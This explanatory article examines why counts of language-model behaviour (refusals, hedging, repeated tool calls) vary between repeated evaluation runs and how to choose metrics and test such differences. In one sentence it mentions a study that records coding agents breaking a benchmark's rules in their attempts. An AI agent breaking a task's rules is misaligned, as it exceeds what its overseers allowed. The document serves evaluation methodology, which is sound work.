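# Run-to-run variation in counts of language-model behaviour: causes, choice of primary metric and reporting

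## What is a behavioural count, and what is held fixed when it is repeated?

A behavioural count is the number of times a language model does some defined thing across a set of outputs, such as refusing a request, hedging, or repeating a step it has already taken. Researchers usually write a fixed set of prompts, let the model answer each one up to a fixed maximum length, and count the behaviour in the answers. If they repeat the process without deliberately changing anything, the count usually differs. How to interpret the difference depends on what they counted and how much actually stayed the same.

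### How a model produces an output

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that a Claude token is about 3.5 English characters, so 2,000 tokens are roughly 7,000 characters, or a little over a thousand words. The model produces an answer one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

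Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through one such step with toy numbers. A customer-support model can look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request, and its scores for these four options are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of option $i$ with score $z_i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. At $T = 1$ the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises the first to 0.869, and raising $T$ to 2 cuts it to 0.453.

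If the decoder always takes the most probable option, the model looks up the order every time. A decoder that samples instead draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the option whose share of the interval contains it. At $T = 1$, the model then denies the request about once in fifty tries, even with the same customer and message. A count over 50 identical requests would be expected to include about one denial, but could easily include none or two.

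The decoder's random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes its whole sequence from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, model, text and arithmetic, the decoder makes the same choices again. Hosted services offer a weaker guarantee. Microsoft, for example, promises only its best effort at repeatable outputs when a user sets a seed, and warns that outputs are generally less repeatable when a request sets a larger maximum length.

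### Counting outputs and counting events

"The model did it 14 times" can mean that 14 outputs show the behaviour or that the behaviour occurred 14 times in total. In the first case, each output adds at most one, so the count cannot exceed the number of outputs. In the second, a single output may contain several of the 14 occurrences, or all of them.

In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested whether a small coding agent solves more programming tasks when software repeatedly shows it its last finding. (An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results.) One of the measures was the number of repeated tool calls. A call counted as a repeat if it came after the software had first shortened the conversation to save space, and if its tool and normalised arguments matched those of any earlier call.

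On one group of 16 tasks, the agent with the reminder got stuck twice. After successfully submitting its patch, it submitted the same patch another 441 times on one task and 385 times on the other. Counted by task, the agent looped on 2 of 16 tasks with the reminder and on none without it. Counted by event, the loops account for 879 repeated calls. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the second would think the repetition was spread across all the tasks.

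Which count is better depends on the question. The number of outputs is the natural choice for asking how many users would run into a behaviour. The number of events suits questions about how much of its budget an agent wastes, as Renor's agent did through loops that did not change whether it solved the task.

In either case, a counting rule is needed to determine what qualifies. The rule may be a word list, a program, a human reader or another model acting as judge. When the safety classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5 decline a request, the response carries the machine-readable label "refusal", according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, so a short script can count these refusals. A refusal that the model phrases in its own words has no such label, and someone has to read the response to identify it. Hedging is easy to find with a list of words such as "perhaps" and "might", and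 since one answer may contain a dozen of them, researchers tend to count events.

When behaviours are long and messy, researchers tend to count the attempts in which they occur rather than each occurrence. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports the share of task attempts by data-analysis agents that turn into long repetitive stretches. Among agents prone to stopping early, that share rose from 11% to 23% when software condensed their working memory. To study unsanctioned actions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) records whether the agent broke the task's rules in each attempt at a programming benchmark, and also uses another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to review the agent's actions. An attempt with several violations would still add only one to a tally of attempts that broke the rules.

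### What a repeat holds fixed

A run is one pass of the evaluation, with every prompt answered under the same settings. A condition is one of the versions being compared, such as Renor's agent with the reminder or the same agent without it. Two runs of the same condition should differ only by chance, while any effect of the intervention also contributes to the difference between runs of different conditions.

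*Jais 3* (2026) describes repeated tests of a family of Arabic-centred models in which only the seed varied. The developers ran each model three times on each benchmark with identical prompts, generation settings and judge models. Almost 90% of the results moved by less than one point between runs. The benchmarks that moved most tended to be small. On one with 100 questions, a size that many behavioural evaluations do not exceed, the standard deviation across runs reached 4.2 points for one model.

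When researchers say they repeated an evaluation with "fixed prompts and token budget", they normally mean that the inputs, the length limit, the model version and the model's settings stayed the same, though each of these needs a caveat.

The inputs include the list of prompts and any standing instructions sent with every prompt. The length limit, or token budget, is a ceiling, so fixing it does not fix the length of the response. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to Claude, describes the limit as an absolute maximum that the model may stop short of. The tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers also count towards the limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that with Claude Fable 5.2 a small budget can run out before any answer appears. The researcher then has no answer to check for the behaviour.

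Version and settings are easy to change by accident. Claude models have an "effort" setting that governs how much they reason. It defaulted to high on Claude Opus 5 and defaults to medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a researcher who swaps the model name and leaves effort unset changes both the model and the effort level, without getting an error message. Researchers cannot control some other settings. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave temperature out of their requests, and its list of request parameters has no seed. Researchers can only leave these settings alone and rely on the provider not to change them.

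The sampled text and its length can still vary between repeats. So can the arithmetic on the server, which can change the output even when the decoder makes no random draws. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave four models 6,596 wordings of school mathematics problems twice with identical settings, always taking the most probable token, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes still changed. If the counting rule is a model that samples its words, its verdict on the same output can also change. The Jais 3 developers removed this sampling by having their judges always take the most probable token.

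A stable total is poor evidence that a model behaved the same way in every run, because changes in individual outputs can offset each other. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, includes five repeats for each of ten model deployments under the same prompts and serving settings. Of the 280 deployment-task pairs, 49 changed between pass and fail at least once. Yet the standard deviation of a deployment's overall score averaged only 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1.

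### Seven, then fourteen

The running example is an invented evaluation. A researcher has 50 prompts, generates one output for each, and caps every output at 2,000 tokens. A counting rule determines whether each output shows a certain behaviour. In the first run, 7 outputs show it. The researcher runs the evaluation again with the same prompts, cap, model version, settings and counting rule, and 14 outputs show it.

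The count has doubled, from 14% of outputs to 28%. Has anything changed?

The increase from 7 to 14 may be due to chance, or the provider may have changed the model overnight without announcing it. If the researcher had added an instruction to the prompts between the runs, the same increase would look like a large effect of that instruction. The totals also don't show whether the 7 prompts from the first run are among the 14 from the second. If the researcher had counted events instead of prompts, a single output with many events could have accounted for the whole increase.

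### These prompts, or prompts like them

A researcher asking whether a model's behaviour has changed needs to specify whether they mean its behaviour on these 50 prompts or on prompts like them. The same count is much stronger evidence about the first than about the second.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates them with one line of algebra. Write the score on prompt $i$ as

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

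where $x_i$ is the average the model would reach if it answered that prompt endlessly, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the particular draw. For a behaviour that an output either shows or does not, $s_i$ is 1 or 0 and $x_i$ is the probability of the behaviour on that prompt. If $x_i$ is 0.3, the luck term is +0.7 when the behaviour appears and −0.3 when it doesn't.

A researcher who cares about these 50 prompts wants the average of the 50 values of $x_i$. Only the luck of the draws stands in the way, and collecting more outputs per prompt wears it down. A researcher who cares about prompts like them wants the average of $x$ over a much larger, unseen collection from which the 50 were a sample; Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls it the "question universe". The choice of prompts is then a second piece of luck, and the two add up:

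$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$$

The first term on the right is how much prompts differ from one another, and the second is the variance of answers to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. In Miller's illustration the values of $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. Drawing four answers per prompt instead of one would halve the variance of the estimated average, but no number of answers could remove more than two thirds of it. Only more prompts can reduce the rest. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the same accounting to code generation, with 16 models and 99 problems, and notes that a verified problem costs much more than an extra output. Researchers therefore have an incentive to add outputs instead of prompts, even though extra outputs remove only part of the uncertainty in the broader claim.

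The narrow question is enough when only the listed prompts matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to pass those questions. A developer who checks every new model against the same 50 prompts that once caused trouble is in much the same position. Most published claims are broader. "The model refuses more often" is a statement about requests in general, and readers will take it that way whatever the prompts were.

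The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls the two quantities "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The terms appear in its *New Report*, which announces *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The wording of the prompts and the method of scoring also cause variation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, lists these separately from the selection of questions and the variation between runs.

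In the invented example, both runs used the same 50 prompts, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the gap between 7 and 14. A hundred more runs would give a very precise estimate of the model's average on those prompts. They would also reduce the uncertainty about its average on similar prompts, but the uncertainty from having chosen these 50 would remain.

### Which number decides

Most evaluations produce several counts, so researchers need to choose a primary metric in advance. This is the one outcome, together with its statistical test, on which they will base the study's main conclusion. Any other count they report is secondary, meaning that it provides context but does not decide that conclusion. The test usually yields a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference.

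Renor's primary metric was the share of the first 48 tasks that the agent solved. It solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it. The p-value was 0.22, so if the reminder had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 22% of the time. Repeated tool calls, measured per shortening of the conversation, were a secondary metric. Even when the agent submitted one patch hundreds of times, those repeats were not used to judge whether the reminder helped it solve tasks.

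## Why do the same prompts and settings give different counts?

Random draws alone could produce the gap between 7 and 14 in the invented evaluation, because a different token near the start of an answer can lead to a different answer.

### One token changes the rest

Each token the decoder draws becomes part of the text the model reads next, so it shifts the probabilities for everything after it.

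Suppose the behaviour is refusal, and a borderline request has two possible first tokens. The model opens with "Sure" 80% of the time and with "I" 20% of the time. After "Sure" it nearly always helps, and refuses only 2.5% of the time. After "I" the answer may continue "can't help with that" or "can explain how", and 60% of these answers are refusals. The overall probability of a refusal is

$$0.8 \times 0.025 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14$$

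With 50 prompts like this one, about 10 answers should open with "I", and a researcher would expect 7 refusals, 6 of them among those 10 answers. If 15 answers open with "I" by chance, the expected number of refusals rises to about 10, and if only 5 do, it falls to about 4. The random draws of later tokens add further variation to the count.

Real answers can branch at every token. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has almost 10<sup>94</sup> possible continuations that are 20 tokens long. Most are extremely improbable, but enough remain that two long sampled answers seldom match word for word. Most of the differences don't affect the count, which changes only when a sampled token leads to text where the behaviour is much more or much less likely.

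### What a fixed seed repeats

In the example, the decoder opens with "Sure" if its random number is below 0.8. With a fixed seed, it draws the same random numbers in every run. If everything else also stays the same, the 50 answers and the count of 7 do not change.

Fixing the seed doesn't change the model's 14% chance of refusing each of these requests. It reproduces one of many possible runs, so repeating that run ten times gives no information about the others, while using ten different seeds would. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which anyone can reproduce from its seed although its result is still a sample.

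Using the same seed for two conditions doesn't make them a matched pair. If the intervention adds a sentence to every prompt, the probabilities shift from the first token onwards. Once the two outputs diverge, the decoder applies the same random numbers to different choices.

Runs with the same seed also differ more often than one might expect. Suppose a tiny difference in the server's arithmetic moves the boundary between "Sure" and "I" from 0.8 to 0.7999. A draw of 0.79995 now gives "I" instead of "Sure". A shift of this size would change about one draw in 10,000, but 50 answers of up to 2,000 tokens each can take 100,000 draws.

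### Temperature 0 and the order of addition

At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so it makes no random draws. Researchers often choose this setting hoping to get the same count every time.

Even when greedy decoding makes a count perfectly repeatable, the count can be a poor guide to what users get. In the example above, greedy decoding opens every answer with "Sure" and then follows the most likely continuation, which almost certainly complies with the request. Over 50 such prompts it would give 0 refusals, while people using the model at temperature 1 would see about 7.

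Answers often change even when the prompts and settings are the same, because computers round numbers. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Language models compute their scores from sums of thousands of numbers, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a score.

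*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that, for language models, the order changes because of other people's requests. Many people attribute the change instead to the cores of a graphics chip (GPU), which work in parallel and may finish in any sequence. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result each time.

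A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can work out whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum across several of them and adds the partial results at the end. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added. The standard routines are therefore not "batch-invariant", meaning that the result for one request can depend on how many others the server processes with it.

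Horace He tested this with Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. He asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and 8 said New York City. Most of the variety must therefore have come from differences later in the texts. When Horace He substituted batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 texts were the same.

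The repeatable version was slower: in a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, after some optimisation, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary version. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same routines, that is now available in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. Researchers who run their own models can choose such a mode, but those who use a hosted service generally have no control over the batch, and setting a seed does not change that.

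### Near-ties and caches

A change in the last digits of a score can alter a greedy choice only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. On one hardware setup, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the decoder picked "have" instead and the two answers diverged. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise finds that rounding is a problem only where several tokens have substantial probability.

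Yuan and colleagues ran four models greedily on twelve setups, covering two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. When one small reasoning model used the common 16-bit number format BF16, more than 90% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point across the setups. With 32-bit numbers, which round much more finely, 2.2% diverged. On a harder test of 30 problems, the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answer to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens, which matters a great deal when counting behaviours under a token budget.

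*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top choice at 32,640 points when the same texts were run alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 points (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of points where the top two scores were closest. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, an answer of 500 tokens would have a 61% chance of at least one change, and an answer of 2,000 tokens a 98% chance. The independence assumption is crude because near-ties cluster, and other models have other rates. Still, the calculation shows why long answers are rarely identical from run to run, even when the rate per token is low.

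Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the effect can disappear at some text lengths and batch sizes. With texts of 512 tokens, batching did not change the gap between the top two scores at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, it changed the gap at more than half of all points for batches of 8 and 16, but at none for a batch of 32. A researcher who repeats a greedy run and gets a perfect match has therefore tested only one combination of length, batch size and hardware, and the match may not hold when heavier load changes the batch size.

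Prefix caching is another source of variation, because it can change the order in which numbers are added. Many servers store intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. This saves a lot of computation in evaluations, where every prompt may start with the same standing instructions.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of the server's cache. It used greedy decoding and a fixed seed, and sent one request at a time to rule out batch effects. It ran 80 tool-using tasks in each of ten configurations of model, number format and serving software. With the cache off, a second run reproduced every token of all 800 attempts. Turning the cache on changed between 36% and 91% of the attempts, depending on the configuration. Repeating the run with the cache on also changed 9% to 78% of them, because the second run reused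 material the first had left in the server's memory. When the cache was restored to the same state before each repeat, the outputs matched again.

When a researcher sends the same 50 prompts twice, the first run may fill the cache for the second. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enabling prefix caching changed the text on 30% to 52% of prompts across three model families.

A count can stay nearly the same even when the text of many answers changes. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that the cache altered 45% of the answers to 500 school mathematics problems. Only 12 answers changed between right and wrong, and the number of correct answers went from 453 to 459, because many different wordings lead to the same final number. Changes in wording affect a count of hedging words more directly, because it measures the wording itself.

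### Sixty thousand attempts by coding agents

Small differences between runs can grow more when the model is running as an agent. If two runs issue different commands, they get different results, and those results also enter the context.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement of this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used a benchmark of 500 real software problems, where automated tests check whether the agent's fix works. They ran three open-weight models with each of two scaffolds, at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. Scaffolds are the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the results. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

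Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, or 11 to 30 tasks out of 500. One agent solved 144 tasks in its worst run and 162 in its best, with nothing deliberately changed. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points based on a single run of each version, but runs of the same agent differed by that much here.

The standard deviation between runs was larger at temperature 0 in four of the six pairings and the same in the other two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, but strong evidence that scores still vary at temperature 0. The setting also changed the behaviour being measured. With the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-Preview, a model trained for coding, solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at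 temperature 0.

Runs with the same prompts and settings can give different counts because their texts diverge early. For DeepSWE-Preview, the median pair of runs first differed at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). The attempts continued for many steps after that.

In one example, two greedy runs of another model worked on the same problem in Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run began to describe a search for a particular class, and the other a check of the source code. The first run then searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the two outcomes to the 94th token. That is plausible, but a single pair of runs can't establish it, because the runs had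 many later chances to diverge.

Many tasks are this finely balanced, though a few would be enough to change the totals. With the more elaborate scaffold at temperature 1, DeepSWE-Preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of the tasks would be solved on some attempts and not on others.

### Refusals

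Behavioural counts are often based on much shorter answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

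For between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once in the 20 responses. Those figures mix the effect of the seed with the effect of temperature. Someone repeating an evaluation keeps the temperature fixed, so the more relevant numbers are the shares of prompts whose verdict changed among five responses at one temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
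|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Temperature 0 clearly reduces the variation here but doesn't eliminate it. The contrast with the coding agents probably has two causes. Larsen capped responses at 512 tokens, and the opening words often determine whether a response is a refusal, before rounding has had much chance to alter the text. Larsen also looked at individual prompts, whereas Bjarnason and colleagues looked at totals, where changes in opposite directions cancel.

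Rounding did eventually change the text. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the prompts, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The verdict on Qwen's responses changed for 9.2% of prompts, so for most prompts the model reworded its answer and got the same verdict.

Some of the changed verdicts came from the judge, which was also sampling, at its default temperature of 1. On 154 prompts where Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0, the judge labelled 9 of the sets inconsistently. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 changed verdicts at temperature 0. The same check on Llama found 1 inconsistent set in 643.

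Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from two of the models. Counting only responses on which both judges agreed cut the share of prompts with changed verdicts from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that the judges don't account for the whole difference, because discarding disputed responses also discards cases where the model's behaviour really did vary. The share across all four models also fell when the three labels were reduced to two, from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

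The share of unstable prompts varied widely by topic. In the part of the study that looked only at Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of 112 copyright-related requests were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label), compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Whether reproducing a copyrighted passage does harm is debatable, and the model's answers vary accordingly. An evaluation made up mostly of borderline requests will give a less stable count than one of the same size made up of flagrantly harmful ones.

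### When something really did change

So far the model has stayed the same. Sometimes it doesn't, and the change can look just like chance in the totals.

Researchers request a hosted model by name, and the provider can often point that name at an updated model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that providers also change safety policies and serving systems without changing the address that requests go to. Sometimes they change the model's hidden instructions. On three occasions in 2025, users of the chatbot Grok on X received a version with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of these changes on rogue employees.

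*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Rounding makes these probabilities vary between requests, so the researchers tested whether the average probabilities had shifted. They found 9 likely changes at the provider Fireworks, or about 2.2 per model per year, compared with 0.8 per model per year at Chutes.

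The method can detect a single step of extra training, and it also reacts to new hardware or software. Many of the changes it finds may be far too small to affect a count of 50 outputs. Other changes are large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 that used the same model name. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in long conversations, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, but this is not a serious weakness because ChatGPT-4o was also tested both times and its results stayed about level.

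A provider may update a model without changing its name, even when the name includes a date that is supposed to identify a fixed version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an apparent case involving a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. The paper's measure of how strongly one set of preferences influenced another averaged 1.18 over eight repeats in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight repeats in June. The difference is much too large to be sampling variation. The authors checked that the procedure and model name were the same and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. However, a fault in their own software could also produce eight exact zeros, and they cite no confirmation of an update from OpenAI, so the evidence for one is only suggestive. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that such updates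 can mean the model someone evaluated is not the one people are using.

Switching provider or hardware can change the counts even when the model's weights are identical. Yuan and colleagues used twelve setups that differed only in this way. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

For agents, the tools' responses can change too. A web search may return different pages from one week to the next, a database may gain rows, or a service may time out. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, but Hydari and Iqbal suggest recording the tools' responses and replaying them in later runs.

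More runs do not average out a change in the model or server load partway through an experiment. Suppose a researcher runs the original prompts 20 times in one week and the prompts with an added instruction 20 times in the next. An update between the two weeks affects only the second set, and extra runs will make the false effect look more certain. Alternating the two conditions over the same hours is safer, because an update or a busy server is likely to affect both.

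## How much should a count vary by chance?

Even if nothing changes between runs, a count that averages 10 can have a standard deviation of less than 2 or more than 7. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average, and its square is the variance. The standard deviation depends mainly on how much the prompts differ in their probability of producing the behaviour, and on whether events come singly or in clusters.

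### Adding up the prompts

Suppose a researcher counts outputs, with one output per prompt. The output for prompt $i$ shows the behaviour with probability $p_i$, and adds 1 to the count if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Its average contribution is therefore $p_i$. With probability $p_i$ the contribution lies $1-p_i$ above that average, and otherwise it lies $p_i$ below, so its variance is

$$p_i(1-p_i)^2 + (1-p_i)p_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i)$$

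This is largest, at 0.25, when the model is equally likely to show the behaviour or not. It is zero when the model always or never shows it. If the model draws each output independently, the variances add up, and over $N$ prompts

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{count}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

Many researchers use the binomial formula instead, $N\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which gives every prompt the average probability $\bar p$. The two are easy to compare. The sum above equals $\sum p_i - \sum p_i^2$. The first part is $N\bar p$. The second is $N\bar p^2$ plus $N$ times the variance of $p$ across prompts, because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. So

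$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) = N\bar p(1-\bar p) - N\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

If every run uses the same prompts, and some prompts are more likely than others to produce the behaviour, the count varies less between runs than the binomial formula gives. In the extreme case, 10 of 50 prompts always produce the behaviour and the other 40 never do. The count is then 10 in every run, while the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.83.

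Such a count follows a Poisson binomial distribution. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) gives the formula above and Wassily Hoeffding's theorem that, among all such counts with the same average, the ordinary binomial is the most spread out. A researcher who repeats the same prompts and applies the binomial formula will therefore seldom raise a false alarm, but may dismiss a real change as chance.

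The theorem also implies that if a count of outputs varies clearly more between runs than the binomial formula allows, the outputs within a run were not independent. Something, such as an update by the provider, must have pushed many of them in the same direction. Even a weak common influence can add this much variation. If every pair of outputs in a run has a correlation of just 0.02, the variance of a count over 50 equally difficult prompts is multiplied by $1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98$.

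### Most prompts are nearly settled

Prompts tend to differ greatly in how likely they are to produce the behaviour being counted. In Larsen's refusal tests, about three quarters of the requests got the same verdict every time, even across four temperatures.

Programming problems show the same pattern. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Yongxi Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each model tried each problem five times under each of two sets of instructions, usually at a temperature of 0.3, and LeetCode's judge checked the programs. With the more detailed instructions, the average model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

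One of the models, GPT-4.1, passed 59.6% of its attempts. At that pass rate, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 4.9 problems for a single run of 99. Summing the variances that Zhou and colleagues estimated for the individual problems gives a standard deviation of only 2.3. A researcher who relied on the binomial formula would expect the model's score on these problems to vary about twice as much between runs as it does.

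### The same gap under three chance models

In the invented evaluation, the count rose from 7 to 14 on the same 50 prompts. How surprising that is depends heavily on which of three chance models we use, even though all three have an average of 10.

If all 50 prompts have a probability of 0.2, the variance of the count in one run is $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 8$. The difference between the counts in two independent runs has twice that variance, 16, so its standard deviation is 4.

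Now suppose that 40 prompts have a probability of 0.05 and the other 10 have a probability of 0.8. The expected count is still $40 \times 0.05 + 10 \times 0.8 = 10$. The variance is $40 \times 0.0475 + 10 \times 0.16 = 3.5$. The formula with the variance of $p$ gives the same result, because $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is 0.09 and $8 - 50 \times 0.09 = 3.5$.

For the last model, suppose the researcher counts events, which come in bursts of five. The bursts occur independently at a steady average rate of two per run, so the number of bursts in a run follows a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the variance of the number of bursts is 2. Each burst adds 5 to the count, so the variance of the count is $5^2 \times 2 = 50$.

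| Chance model, all with mean 10 | SD of one run | SD of the difference between two runs | Chance of a gap of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts at 0.2 | 2.83 | 4.0 | about 10% |
| 40 prompts at 0.05 and 10 at 0.8 | 1.87 | 2.65 | about 1.4% |
| Bursts of five, two per run on average | 7.1 | 10 | about 44% |

A gap of 7 between the two totals is unremarkable if the events come in bursts, mildly unusual if all prompts are equally likely to produce the behaviour, and good evidence of a change if most prompts almost always or almost never produce it. A researcher can't determine which of these applies from the totals alone.

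The burst model is deliberately crude. It can only produce multiples of five, so counts of 7 and 14 could not occur, and the smallest possible gap above 7 between two counts is 10. Real bursts vary in length, which allows any total and, for the same average length, makes the variance even larger.

### Looking at which prompts changed

When the researcher counts outputs, the results for individual prompts help to choose between the models. For each prompt, the difference between two runs is 0 if the result stayed the same and +1 or −1 if it changed, so the squared difference is 0 for an unchanged prompt and 1 for a changed one. If nothing about the language model has changed, the average difference is zero, and the expected number of changed prompts equals the variance of the difference between the two totals.

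If fifty prompts each have a 0.2 probability of showing the behaviour, about 16 should change between two runs, meaning they show it in one run but not the other. For the mixture of 0.05 and 0.8, about 7 should change. The standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is estimated as the square root of the number of changed prompts. In the example, where the counts are 7 and 14, only 7 prompts have changed if the original 7 all show the behaviour again, and the estimate is $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65. If the two groups don't overlap at all, 21 prompts have changed and the estimate is 4.6. The same totals are therefore much more surprising when all the original prompts repeat, which is why paired tests use the prompt-level results.

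More runs improve the estimate of the variance between runs, but only if the researcher keeps the results for each prompt. Wang simulated 100 questions answered five times each, with every answer equally likely to be right or wrong, and estimated this variance in two ways. The estimates based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of those based on the individual questions. A researcher who publishes only the standard deviation of five totals discards most of the information about how much runs vary.

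### Twenty-one coin tosses

Sometimes only the totals are available. If events are independent and rare, a Poisson model gives a simple exact comparison. There were 21 events across the two runs. If the rate was the same in both, each event was equally likely to fall in either run, as though a coin had decided. The chance that 21 tosses split 14 to 7 or more unevenly, in either direction, is

$$2 \times \frac{1}{2^{21}}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{21}{k} \approx 0.19$$

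A gap this large would occur in about one pair of runs in five. This is higher than the 10% for 50 prompts with a probability of 0.2 each, partly because the Poisson model doesn't limit the number of events per output and so has a variance of 10 instead of 8. The test is also slightly conservative, because with 21 events in total the gap must be odd, which leaves only a few widely spaced p-values.

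The calculation treats the 21 events as independent. If they come in bursts, they provide fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose one run has 10 events and another has 20. If all 30 are independent, the coin-tossing calculation gives a p-value of 0.10. If they form two bursts in the first run and four in the second, the same calculation applied to the bursts gives 0.69.

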